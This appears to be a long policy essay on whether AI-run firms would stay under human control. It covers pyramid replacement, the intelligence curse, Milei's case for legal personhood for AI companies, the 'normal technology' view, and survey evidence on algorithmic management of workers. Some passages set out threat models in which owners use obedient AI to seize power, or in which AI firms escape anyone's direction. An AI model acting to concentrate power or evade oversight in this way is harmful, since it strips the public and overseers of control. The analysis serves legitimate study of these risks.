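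In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe "pyramid replacement", in which an office-based company could lose its staff in six stages. The company first hires fewer beginners, then none. A recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason for layoffs, which later reach the managers and leave only the top executives, directing AI agents. At the last stage, the boards of a few companies dismiss the executives too. Drago and Laine assume that an AI system will do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, and that rivals will force reluctant companies to follow. They admit that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this, and call the last stage their most speculative. People may have advantages in long-term planning, taste and local knowledge that keep them in the chief executive's job for years.

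### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's title adapts the term "resource curse", which describes how the rentier states Kulveit and colleagues discuss can neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine stress how a similar income from AI would affect the incentives of people who hold power in companies as well as governments.

A ruler who cares only about revenue will build schools if training a worker costs him 5 and the worker then pays 8 more in tax over her career. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to 1, he loses 4 on each worker he trains, so he closes the schools. In a separate essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago applies this reasoning to education, jobs and support for the unemployed. A company that trains its staff would make the same calculation.

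An elected government has another reason to build schools, because parents vote. When Qureshi put a similar objection to her, Hadshar agreed that the United States was unlikely to take the vote away. She imagined that political parties would use AI systems supplied by technology companies to choose their candidates. The candidates would compete over who offered the best handouts, and voters would be content because they were getting richer, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. For this to happen, both parties would have to accept biased systems, and journalists and rival companies would have to miss the bias or fail to make people care about it. Hadshar offered the scenario only as an illustration of how elections could lose their force.

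### Has staff refusal restrained companies?

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google's staff had less success in April 2024, when some of them held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 employees within days and others soon afterwards, and kept the contract. One plausible reason is that AI specialists were very hard to replace in 2018, whereas by 2024 the large technology companies had been cutting jobs for more than a year. If so, AI would weaken this check before it replaced anyone, because a company that could replace its staff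 would have less reason to listen to them.

Employees can also protect an executive from the people who are supposed to control him. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If AI systems controlled by the board had been doing the work, the board could have dismissed him and kept the company running. Replacing employees who can refuse with AI therefore strengthens whoever controls the AI, and a company could arrange for that to be its board.

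### Can executives rule what they cannot follow?

An executive with a million AI agents could read almost none of what they did. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, she need not lose anything by this, provided the system always has a proposal and its goals match hers exactly. She could set the goals and leave the rest to the system, as a monarch might with ministers who share his aims.

The owner cannot know how closely the system's aims match her own unless she checks, and she has stopped checking. She is also likely to control only what she measures. Suppose the owner of a delivery company tells its AI to double profits in the north, and it does so partly by dismissing the couriers who are slowest on stairs, most of whom are over fifty. She got the profits she ordered, but no person chose the dismissals, and nobody will reverse them unless someone looks at the couriers' ages.

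An owner can therefore rule some parts of a firm while other parts run without her. The second view requires only that she rule some parts. An executive who wanted to crush a rival or punish a critic would soon see whether it had happened.

### Who is left to say no

Shareholders, directors, courts and rival firms would remain as checks after the staff had gone, though some of these checks are already weak. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. A board with its own AI auditor might be stronger than today's boards because the auditor could read every transaction, but it would need access that the chief executive could not restrict.

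Courts are better placed to deal with these firms than with the companies Harari warns about, which have no human in charge, because a controlling owner can go to prison. But prosecutors often learn of corporate crimes from employees, and a firm with five employees has few witnesses. Detailed records of what the AI systems did could make up for this if the law required firms to keep them and the owner could not delete them.

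Hadshar considers the remaining opposition the strongest objection to her view. Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group gained control, including many of today's rich and the staff of rival AI companies, so they have good reason to stop it. She replies that events might move too fast for them, that secret deals would be hard to see, and that AI could make many of them rich enough not to mind. These replies are much more plausible if AI capability jumps suddenly than if it improves slowly, which would give the losers time to organise.

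The two fears call for different remedies. Making AI systems more obedient to their owners would help if the danger is that nobody controls them, but it would make rule by owners easier. Training them to refuse illegal orders would limit the owners, but it would also mean that owners could not fully command their systems. Hadshar thinks even audits for secret loyalties might shift the chance of taking power from one group to another without reducing the overall risk. She leans towards giving legislators, judges and journalists access to the best AI systems, so that an owner's AI is not the only capable one. If an owner controls the firm, a court can also change whom it obeys by jailing or removing that owner. This would achieve little in Critch's production web, where the firms no longer follow anyone's instructions.

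## The view that competition and the state keep AI-run firms subordinate

People who hold the third view can accept that AI will make many of a firm's decisions and still expect the firm to remain weak, because rivals can take its customers and a government can close it. Some also expect organisations to hand over decisions to AI slowly, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

### Milei's case for legal status

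The Office of the President of Argentina published Javier Milei's official reply to Harari, *Legal personhood for AI companies*, on 18 June 2026. Milei argued from company law that a firm with legal personhood has its own net worth, so anyone it cheats knows whom to sue and which assets to claim. Harari had argued that AI-run firms would be riskier than ordinary ones. Milei replied that this makes legal status more necessary, since the victims of a risky firm need assets they can claim.

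Milei promised that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. Harari also feared that AI systems would exploit loopholes. Milei pointed out that people do too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy trader that hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001.

Milei's argument is strong if the alternative is an AI system that trades with no legal status. In Alexander's story of the automated ride service, an injured passenger would have nobody left to sue once the police had arrested the programmer. The argument is weaker if the alternative is an ordinary company that uses AI, because the victim can sometimes sue the directors as well as the company.

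According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, the proposal would also give these firms limited liability, as ordinary companies have. Victims could then claim only what the firm owns. Suppose an AI-run firm with $2 million in assets considers a shortcut that has a four-in-five chance of earning $1 million and a one-in-five chance of earning nothing and causing $10 million of harm. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1.2 million on average by taking the shortcut. Because it can lose only $2 million, it gains $400,000 on average. If the harm happens, the victims get 20 cents for every dollar they lost.

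The same calculation applies to a company with human managers, but those managers can also be imprisoned, so the same legal penalties would be lighter in practice for a firm without human managers.

Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring AI-run firms to carry insurance. An insurer that had to pay the full $10 million would charge at least $2 million to cover the shortcut, twice what the shortcut could earn, so the firm would not take the shortcut. Milei did not propose this in his reply. Insurance would work badly for harms that nobody can price or that are too large for any insurer to cover.

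Without such a rule, competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that pays for only part of the harm it does can undercut a more careful rival. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argued that AI developers similarly underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

### Would an AI manager fear bankruptcy?

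Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself by worrying that an AI system cannot go to prison while also comparing its bankruptcy to death. If bankruptcy is death, he argued, the system has more at stake than a human executive and should keep strictly within the law. He recalled an Isaac Asimov story in which the leading candidate in a political campaign may be a robot, and took from it that a robot would work around the clock and be scrupulously honest. "Nobody knows for sure," Milei wrote, but he thought AI-run firms would probably take fewer risks than people do.

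This view assumes that an AI manager cares whether its firm survives. Milei took this assumption from Harari, and neither gave evidence for it. A system instructed to maximise this year's profit may attach no value to the firm's existence next year. Its developer may also be running copies of it in a thousand other firms, and those copies would keep running if this firm closed. Bankruptcy would not threaten such a system as death or prison threatens a person, and whether it obeyed the law would depend on its training and instructions.

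If the system does care, fear of bankruptcy would make it careful while the firm is healthy, because a lawsuit could ruin the firm. In a failing firm, the same fear would make it less careful, as Harari warned. Milei's argument is therefore much stronger for firms with plenty of money than for firms about to run out. Bank regulators already step in when a bank's capital falls too low, before it is insolvent. A law on AI-run firms could similarly hand control to a human administrator once a firm's assets fell below a set level.

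### What competition does and does not discipline

Milei also expected AI to make firms smaller. If AI lowers the barriers to entry in many trades, a successful firm will soon have new rivals, and a company "will always be one step away from irrelevance". He worried more about states, because only governments have a monopoly of power.

AI may well make it easier to open a delivery company or a design studio while leaving the suppliers these businesses depend on as concentrated as before. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, divides the AI industry into four layers, which are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, and he notes that they are expanding into the neighbouring layers. Fifty new delivery companies in a city could all rent their computing from these three firms.

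Even a market without such bottlenecks rewards firms only for what their customers notice and pay for. People ordering parcels notice the price and whether the parcel is late, but they can't see whether a person reviewed a courier's dismissal. This is why both owners in the example of the two delivery companies dropped the reviews. A market could therefore consist of many small firms that could each fail at any time, with no human effectively in charge of any of them. No single firm could rule anybody, which supports most of Milei's argument, but it doesn't address Critch's fear about what the firms would do together.

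Milei also argued that dystopias defeat themselves, because an economy of haves and have-nots would not have enough buyers and would "simply grind to a halt". That would be true if firms had to sell to ordinary households. But Alexander's closed loop of mining robots and steel has no households in it, and a few very rich owners might buy enough to keep other firms busy. Even if Milei is right, a stalled economy would do little to protect the have-nots.

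Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also rely on competition, but they expect it to work only where the state sets the rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers once cut back on safety to keep up with their rivals. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a company was, so companies could leave them to bear the cost of poor safety. Companies stopped competing in this way when regulators made them bear that cost themselves.

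Their modern example is the self-driving car. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo, which leads the market. Social media is a counterexample. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

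Software that manages workers probably resembles social media more than cars, because its harms are harder to trace. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, there is a wreck and a police report, but a courier who gets fewer shifts may never learn that a program caused it. Regulators could make these harms easier to trace by requiring firms to record such decisions and explain them to the worker. Until they do, careless firms will not face the consequences that Cruise did.

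### The powers of states

Bremmer argued in 2021 that it was time to think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states, according to Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021). Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that November in a *Foreign Policy* column, which Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes at length. Walt thinks states are more likely to prevail. He argues that companies have limited liability and legal personhood only because governments granted them. In an emergency such as the 2008 financial crisis, he adds, people turn to their government and not to Tim Cook, who headed Apple when Walt was writing. He also notes that only states can legitimately use force.

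The argument about privileges is especially strong for AI-run firms. A human trader whose company loses its registration still has a name, a bank account and the right to sign a contract, but an AI system has these only if the law provides them or a person lends it theirs. Milei drew on the same idea when Harari raised the Dutch East India Company, replying that the company's sovereign powers came from the state.

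Governments have also used their powers against very large firms. American courts broke up the oil company Standard Oil in 1911, and an antitrust case led to the breakup of the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Walt's example was Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which suddenly could not get the chips it needed because the United States had blocked the sales. The United States could do this because it controls technology that chipmakers everywhere use. Huawei came back in 2023 with phones that used chips from SMIC, a manufacturer partly owned by the Chinese state. The episode fits Walt's view that states decide, and he is right about states as a class, but few other governments could have done the same to Huawei. A small country that faced a foreign AI-run firm would have to rely on its control of its own territory.

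Alex Pentland of MIT, whose comment appears beside Walt's column, called the choice between states and technology companies a "false dichotomy". He said China could not govern so completely without its technology. Bremmer disagreed with Walt less than their exchange suggests. He had argued that governments would fight back, and in one of his three possible futures they reasserted control over a fragmented internet. His later worry, that corporate and state power are fusing, is harder for Walt to answer, because a government that depends on a firm's surveillance tools may not want to restrain the firm, even though Walt showed that governments can.

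A government that wants to restrain a firm must also be able to run it or do without it. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, it kept the branches open with most of the existing staff. Suppose it seized a food distributor whose AI system did the ordering, pricing and routing. If the firm owned the system and ran it on servers in Britain, the takeover might be easier than Northern Rock's, because the government would not have to persuade the people doing that work to stay. If the firm rented the system from a foreign vendor, the vendor could end the contract, leaving the government with lorries and warehouses but nobody who knew how to coordinate them. The government could prepare by requiring the firm to keep a working copy of the software in the country and having officials practise using it. These precautions would cost money every year, and voters would see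 no benefit until a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the American government is good at this kind of patient work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they write that decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have "hobbled" it. The president can still act alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, and they cite a concerning example of state control, the government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Such a government could badly hurt one firm that offended it and still fail to audit hundreds of AI-run firms year after year.

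### Why organisations may hand over decisions slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and changing how people and organisations work as separate stages. Faster invention does not speed up the later stages much. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

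They think the delay is longest where mistakes do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

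Applied to running a firm, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a company tries a system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones, and a system that took its orders too literally would fail at the small ones. Handing over longer chains of work also makes it harder for people to see what the system is doing, which leads to expensive errors, and they expect these errors to act as a "natural check". They predict that market forces, more than regulation, will keep people in control, and that more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems.

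Proponents of this view do not expect people to approve every decision. They concede that under such a rule, either the approver would accept decisions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, automatic stops, and alarms that alert a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. The manager with 10,000 dispatch decisions a day could have the software freeze all dismissals if their number doubled in a week. This costs almost nothing, so a rival would gain little by leaving it out. A firm will pay for alarms against errors that cost it money, but it has less reason to guard against dismissing the couriers who are slowest on stairs, which may save it money.

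By 2026, software engineering had become the best test of the argument. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI now writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. Each takes roughly a third of the effort, and AI has reduced only the effort of building.

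If AI instantly did the middle third of the engineers' work, and deciding and checking took as long as before, the same engineers would produce 50% more. That would be useful but would hardly end the profession. People's decisions and checks would then make up nearly all the remaining labour cost, so a company that found a way to drop them would gain a larger advantage over its rivals than before. Mounk similarly objected that a company built around AI from the start might organise accountability quite differently. Most of the evidence so far comes from companies designed for human workers.

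In a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Many of the limits on AI come from laws, habits and institutions, and a system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. They admitted, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

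The prediction about market forces has become harder to defend. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, describe a Silicon Valley programme devoted "almost entirely" to automating human labour, and attribute this partly to economic incentives. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses are choosing AI that works with people, after attempts at full automation disappointed them. Investors may be paying developers to replace workers while customers find that replacement doesn't work yet. If so, market forces may favour human control only until the systems stop failing.

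Other critics accept that change will be slow but doubt that this is reassuring. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. That step matters here because Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, and theirs ends with people losing control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions. If the post represents him accurately, his view allows for firms whose executives have formal authority but little real authority, though later than others expect.

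Slow adoption would still help, because it would give governments time to require audits, insurance and second suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as much as a prediction, and the outcome they describe depends partly on governments using that time.

### What would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument, which is about what organisations do with AI. They propose watching how fast organisations adopt new applications. Millions of people using chatbots to draft emails would be little evidence about control. If large companies let AI systems set prices, choose suppliers and dismiss staff within two or three years, without first testing them for long on smaller decisions, that would count heavily against their argument.

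Researchers could test whether competition keeps AI-run firms subordinate by comparing firms in the same trade, some run by people and some by AI. If the firms run by people lost customers even where insurance or the courts made every firm pay for the harm it did, competition would be removing human control, and not because some firms left damages unpaid. Court records would show whether people injured by AI-run firms collected the damages they were awarded. Argentina could provide the first such records if it adopts Milei's proposal.

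The most serious evidence against Walt would come from a country with working courts and police. Its government might order an AI-run firm to stop doing something, then withdraw the order because enforcing it would leave shops without food. Or it might seize the firm, switch off the AI system, and a few months later pay the same vendor to switch it on again.

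## How far software already manages workers

Researchers have far more evidence about software that manages workers, the first link in the chain, than about any of the other links. Few people doubt that such software is common. The disagreement is about how much it decides without a person and how much it affects the workers it directs.

### From ride apps to a general term

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" and defined it to include both the software and the company rules and practices around it. The study drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities and 12 passengers, and on drivers' posts in online forums. A few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers because the app did most of the managing.

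When a passenger asked for a ride, the app usually offered the job to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. Drivers could not choose their passengers and could refuse one only by letting the time run out. The app's map coloured the areas where fares had risen, which encouraged drivers to go there. Passengers rated the driver out of five stars after each trip, and the app calculated each driver's acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that the driver took. The companies could review drivers who scored poorly or immediately deactivate them by closing their accounts.

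Drivers cooperated more when an assignment made sense to them. One accepted pickups as far as 17 miles away because he could tell that few other drivers were out. Another refused a pickup more than ten minutes away because he saw three drivers much closer to the passenger and assumed the app had made a mistake. The app gave no explanation in either case. Drivers also learned enough about how the app matched them with passengers to influence it, for instance by switching it off on the way back from a long trip or staying away from bars.

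*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) fits findings like these into Richard Edwards's 1979 theory, which divides employers' control of work into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. The paper identifies two ways in which employers use software for each. Employers direct workers by *restricting* what they can see or choose and by *recommending* what to do. They evaluate workers by *recording* what they do and *rating* it. They discipline workers by *replacing* those who fall short and *rewarding* those who comply.

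All six appear in the ride apps of 2015. The companies restricted drivers with the 15-second window and recommended where to go with the coloured map. They recorded acceptance rates, collected ratings from passengers and replaced drivers by deactivating them. They also occasionally rewarded drivers by guaranteeing hourly pay to those who accepted enough jobs.

Employers have used machines to set the pace of work since the first assembly lines. But an assembly line runs at the same speed for everyone working on it, and they can all see how fast it is going. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software can record far more about each worker and respond immediately, using rules the worker often cannot see. They describe what employers can do with software, but finding out how many do it requires surveys.

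### Building a shift

Scheduling software in a shop, restaurant or warehouse first forecasts demand for each hour of the coming weeks, using past sales and factors such as holidays, weather and promotions. It then divides the forecast by the number of customers or orders that one worker should handle in an hour to get the number of workers needed. Finally it assigns named people to shifts, within limits such as availability, contracted hours, legal rest periods and the wage budget. In many firms a manager can change the schedule before the staff see it.

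Suppose a warehouse expects 120 orders an hour and has a target of 20 per worker. The software schedules six packers, who have three minutes for each order. If head office raises the target to 24, the software schedules five, who have two and a half minutes. The sixth packer loses the shift, the others have to work 20% faster, and the labour cost of each order falls by a sixth. Nobody has told the packers to hurry, and the local manager receives a roster with five names and may never learn that the target changed.

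The higher target also removes spare capacity. If 144 orders arrive in one hour, six packers can clear them by temporarily working at 24 an hour each. Five packers who already work at that rate can finish only 120, so 24 orders wait for the next hour. In a shop, the same shortage means some customers leave without buying anything, and the scheduling software does not account for them unless the firm records the lost sales.

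A randomised experiment at the clothing chain Gap suggests that this cost can be substantial. In 2015 and 2016, a team that included Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan worked with 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. Managers in a randomly chosen group of stores gave staff more regular shifts, promised some part-timers a minimum number of hours, let staff swap shifts through an app and added people when more staff seemed likely to raise sales. Sales per hour worked rose by about 5% compared with the other stores. The researchers also traced much of the last-minute rescheduling to headquarters, which changed promotions late and sent stores inaccurate information about deliveries.

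The experiment covered a few stores in one chain and changed several practices at once, so we can't tell which of them raised productivity. But it is evidence against the assumption that the tightest roster is the most profitable. Scheduling software that minimises wages per forecast customer may be optimising the wrong thing, and a firm would find this out only by trying a different way of scheduling.

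### Matching jobs and setting pay

For each job, a dispatch program compares the available workers, usually by distance, and offers the job to one of them. Pay used to be a separate and simpler calculation. When Uber started in Britain, it calculated the fare from the time and distance of the trip and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing what it calls dynamic pricing, first in London. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

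*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Under data protection law, people in Britain can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The Oxford researchers obtained the records by working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for gig workers.

How much hourly pay fell depends on what counts as work. Uber pays drivers from the moment they accept a job until they drop off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. Binns and colleagues compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it, adjusting for inflation. By Uber's definition, average hourly pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. By the tribunal's definition, it fell from £22.20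 to £19.06, or 14%. These figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from waiting time, which Uber does not pay for. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and Binns and colleagues found that the mean did stay at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips while paying the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. It tended to keep a larger share of the more expensive fares, so it could take more money without changing its average share. The amount it kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Drivers could not have seen this increase by looking only at the weekly average that Uber began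 showing in the app around the end of 2024.

Among the 114 drivers whose records covered both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. The 21 whose hourly earnings rose had somewhat higher acceptance rates, but the researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience.

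Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored the predictions with R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. A model trained on 2022 scored far below zero for 2023, so what drivers had learned from experience would have misled them badly. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new pay follows patterns that can be learned, at least by a computer with more than 60 facts about every trip.

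The drivers were volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, and some may have joined because they already had a grievance. Passenger and driver numbers were changing at the same time, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. Their finding that Uber's share varies from trip to trip does not have this problem, because it comes directly from Uber's own records. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects trip data from drivers to help labour organisers, put ride companies' average share at 30%.

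Davis expects companies to work out the least that each worker will accept. The audit doesn't show whether Uber does this. When pay varies by trip, only Uber could easily tell whether the software was responding to local demand or to what it had learned about the driver.

### Tracking pace and dismissing workers

In an Amazon warehouse, workers scan each item as they pick, pack or shelve it. Amazon uses the scans to measure how many items each person handles per hour and the length of every gap between scans, which it has called "time off task". Software compares these figures with a standard for the job. If a packer with a target of 24 orders an hour works at that pace for 50 minutes and spends the other ten looking for tape, the recorded rate is 20, and the record doesn't include the reason unless someone adds it.

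In 2019 The Verge published a letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over union rights. The lawyer wrote that this system automatically generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The company replied that supervisors could override the system, which would mean that workers it flagged for termination were dismissed unless a supervisor intervened.

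In December 2023, France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million and described how it monitored workers. The company recorded when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which it treated as a sign of careless work. It also recorded when a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more, and interruptions of one to ten minutes. Supervisors could see all three measures. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed.

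The evidence on injuries comes from investigators rather than experiments. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also reported that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had linked a faster pace to more injuries. Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents. A higher injury rate would be consistent with the rate system causing harm but would not prove it, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in size, robots and the kind of goods they handle.

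### Three surveys and what they count

The largest figures come from the OECD's survey of mid-level managers, which covered 6,047 people according to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's policy brief on the results, reports that 90% of the American managers worked in firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools listed in the survey, while most Japanese firms that used any had only one.

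A firm counts as a user if it has even one tool, such as an electronic time clock. The headline figures also don't distinguish programs that suggest a roster to a manager from programs that send it straight to staff. Tools that can directly hurt someone are much rarer. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that punish poor performance.

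The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers instead of managers and used a narrower definition of algorithmic management. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on its AIM-WORK survey. In late 2024 and early 2025, interviewers phoned a random sample of mobile numbers and spoke to 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries. The survey treated monitoring separately and asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers usually do.

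| What the automatic system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts if a worker's rating is too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% |

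These figures come closest to measuring how many workers are managed by software that makes decisions instead of assisting with them. Software automatically sets rosters for about a quarter of workers and automatically takes shifts away from about one in fourteen. The figures can be too high or too low. A worker who gets her shifts through an app may not know that a supervisor edited them first, and another may think his supervisor chose his tasks when the supervisor only passed on what the software proposed.

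The use of algorithmic management varies widely between countries. In Poland 40% of workers received their tasks automatically, compared with 7% in Greece and Bulgaria. In Spain 16% could lose shifts over a low rating, compared with 1% in Finland. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point out that Spain and Poland, where algorithmic management is most intense, have many temporary and insecure jobs. This suggests that the same software will give firms more power over workers they can easily let go.

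The OECD and AIM-WORK results look very different but are compatible, because a firm may use a tool for only a few of its staff or only to record hours. In Germany, 78% of managers worked in firms with at least one tool, and 23% of workers were assigned their hours automatically.

Software manages workers most intensively in online platform work, where people take jobs such as programming, translating or teaching through a website and do them remotely. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 of these workers in 15 countries, according to Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*. The survey used a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach, so the results may not hold for all platform workers. Other surveys put platform work of every kind at 2% to 5% of EU employment.

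According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), platforms tracked the working time of 78% of these workers, monitored the communications of 67%, and recorded the screens or keystrokes of 53%. More than 40% worked on platforms that issued warnings for poor work, and between 20% and 27% worked on platforms that could suspend or remove them immediately. About a third faced no penalties of this kind.

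Eurofound grouped the answers into four patterns. The largest, which covered 43% of the workers, combined heavy monitoring with rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Only 14% had light monitoring and a free choice of tasks. More than half of the software developers were in the most controlled group, even though people often assume that software can manage only simple, repetitive work. According to Eurofound, this is probably because platforms split professional jobs into small, specific tasks that a program can time and score.

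### What managers and workers report

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved. They had more information, decided faster and felt they had more autonomy. Managers also often reported greater satisfaction with their own jobs, according to the full OECD study. 60% said the tools had made analytical skills more important, while only 3% said they had made them less important.

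These are managers' opinions of their own decisions, and the survey had no outside measure of whether the decisions were better. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to say it made no difference or increased bias. Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. Besides unclear accountability, 27% could not follow the logic of the software's decisions, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health.

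Nearly nine in ten managers said that their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms claimed to consult workers but mostly consulted managers.

The average effects on workers in AIM-WORK are very small. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted how many of the eight practices each worker was subject to and compared this with working conditions. The count had a correlation of −0.05 with autonomy and 0.01 with stress. A correlation of −0.05 means that algorithmic management and autonomy share about a quarter of one per cent of their variation. The researchers call this an initial exploration because they have not yet allowed for differences between countries and industries.

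An average can hide the jobs where the effect is large. About 2% of workers were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management, and they reported more stress and less autonomy. Another 7%, mostly in industries such as transport and mining, had software that tracked their location and directed their work, and they also reported more stress and less autonomy. A further 9%, many of them in banking and insurance, had software that monitored their computer use and scored their performance, and their conditions were not significantly worse. Which practices a firm combines therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses the software at all.

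Surveys in the Nordic countries suggest that how a firm introduces the software also matters. In a Norwegian survey, part of a policy study by the Brussels think tank FEPS, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, more work, lower trust and higher stress. The Norwegian author, Hilde Nagell, argues that these effects are avoidable and depend largely on conditions in the workplace. In the Finnish part of the study, fewer than half of the workers were satisfied with what their employer had told them or felt able to influence decisions about the software. All of these surveys compare people at one point in time. Firms may choose to automate jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work, in which case the surveys would make the software look worse than it is.

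### What language models have added

Older management software works with things a program can count, such as orders, minutes, star ratings and miles. Language models can also hold a conversation, ask follow-up questions and write a summary for a manager, so software can now do some of the management work that depended on talking to people. The best evidence so far is about job interviews.

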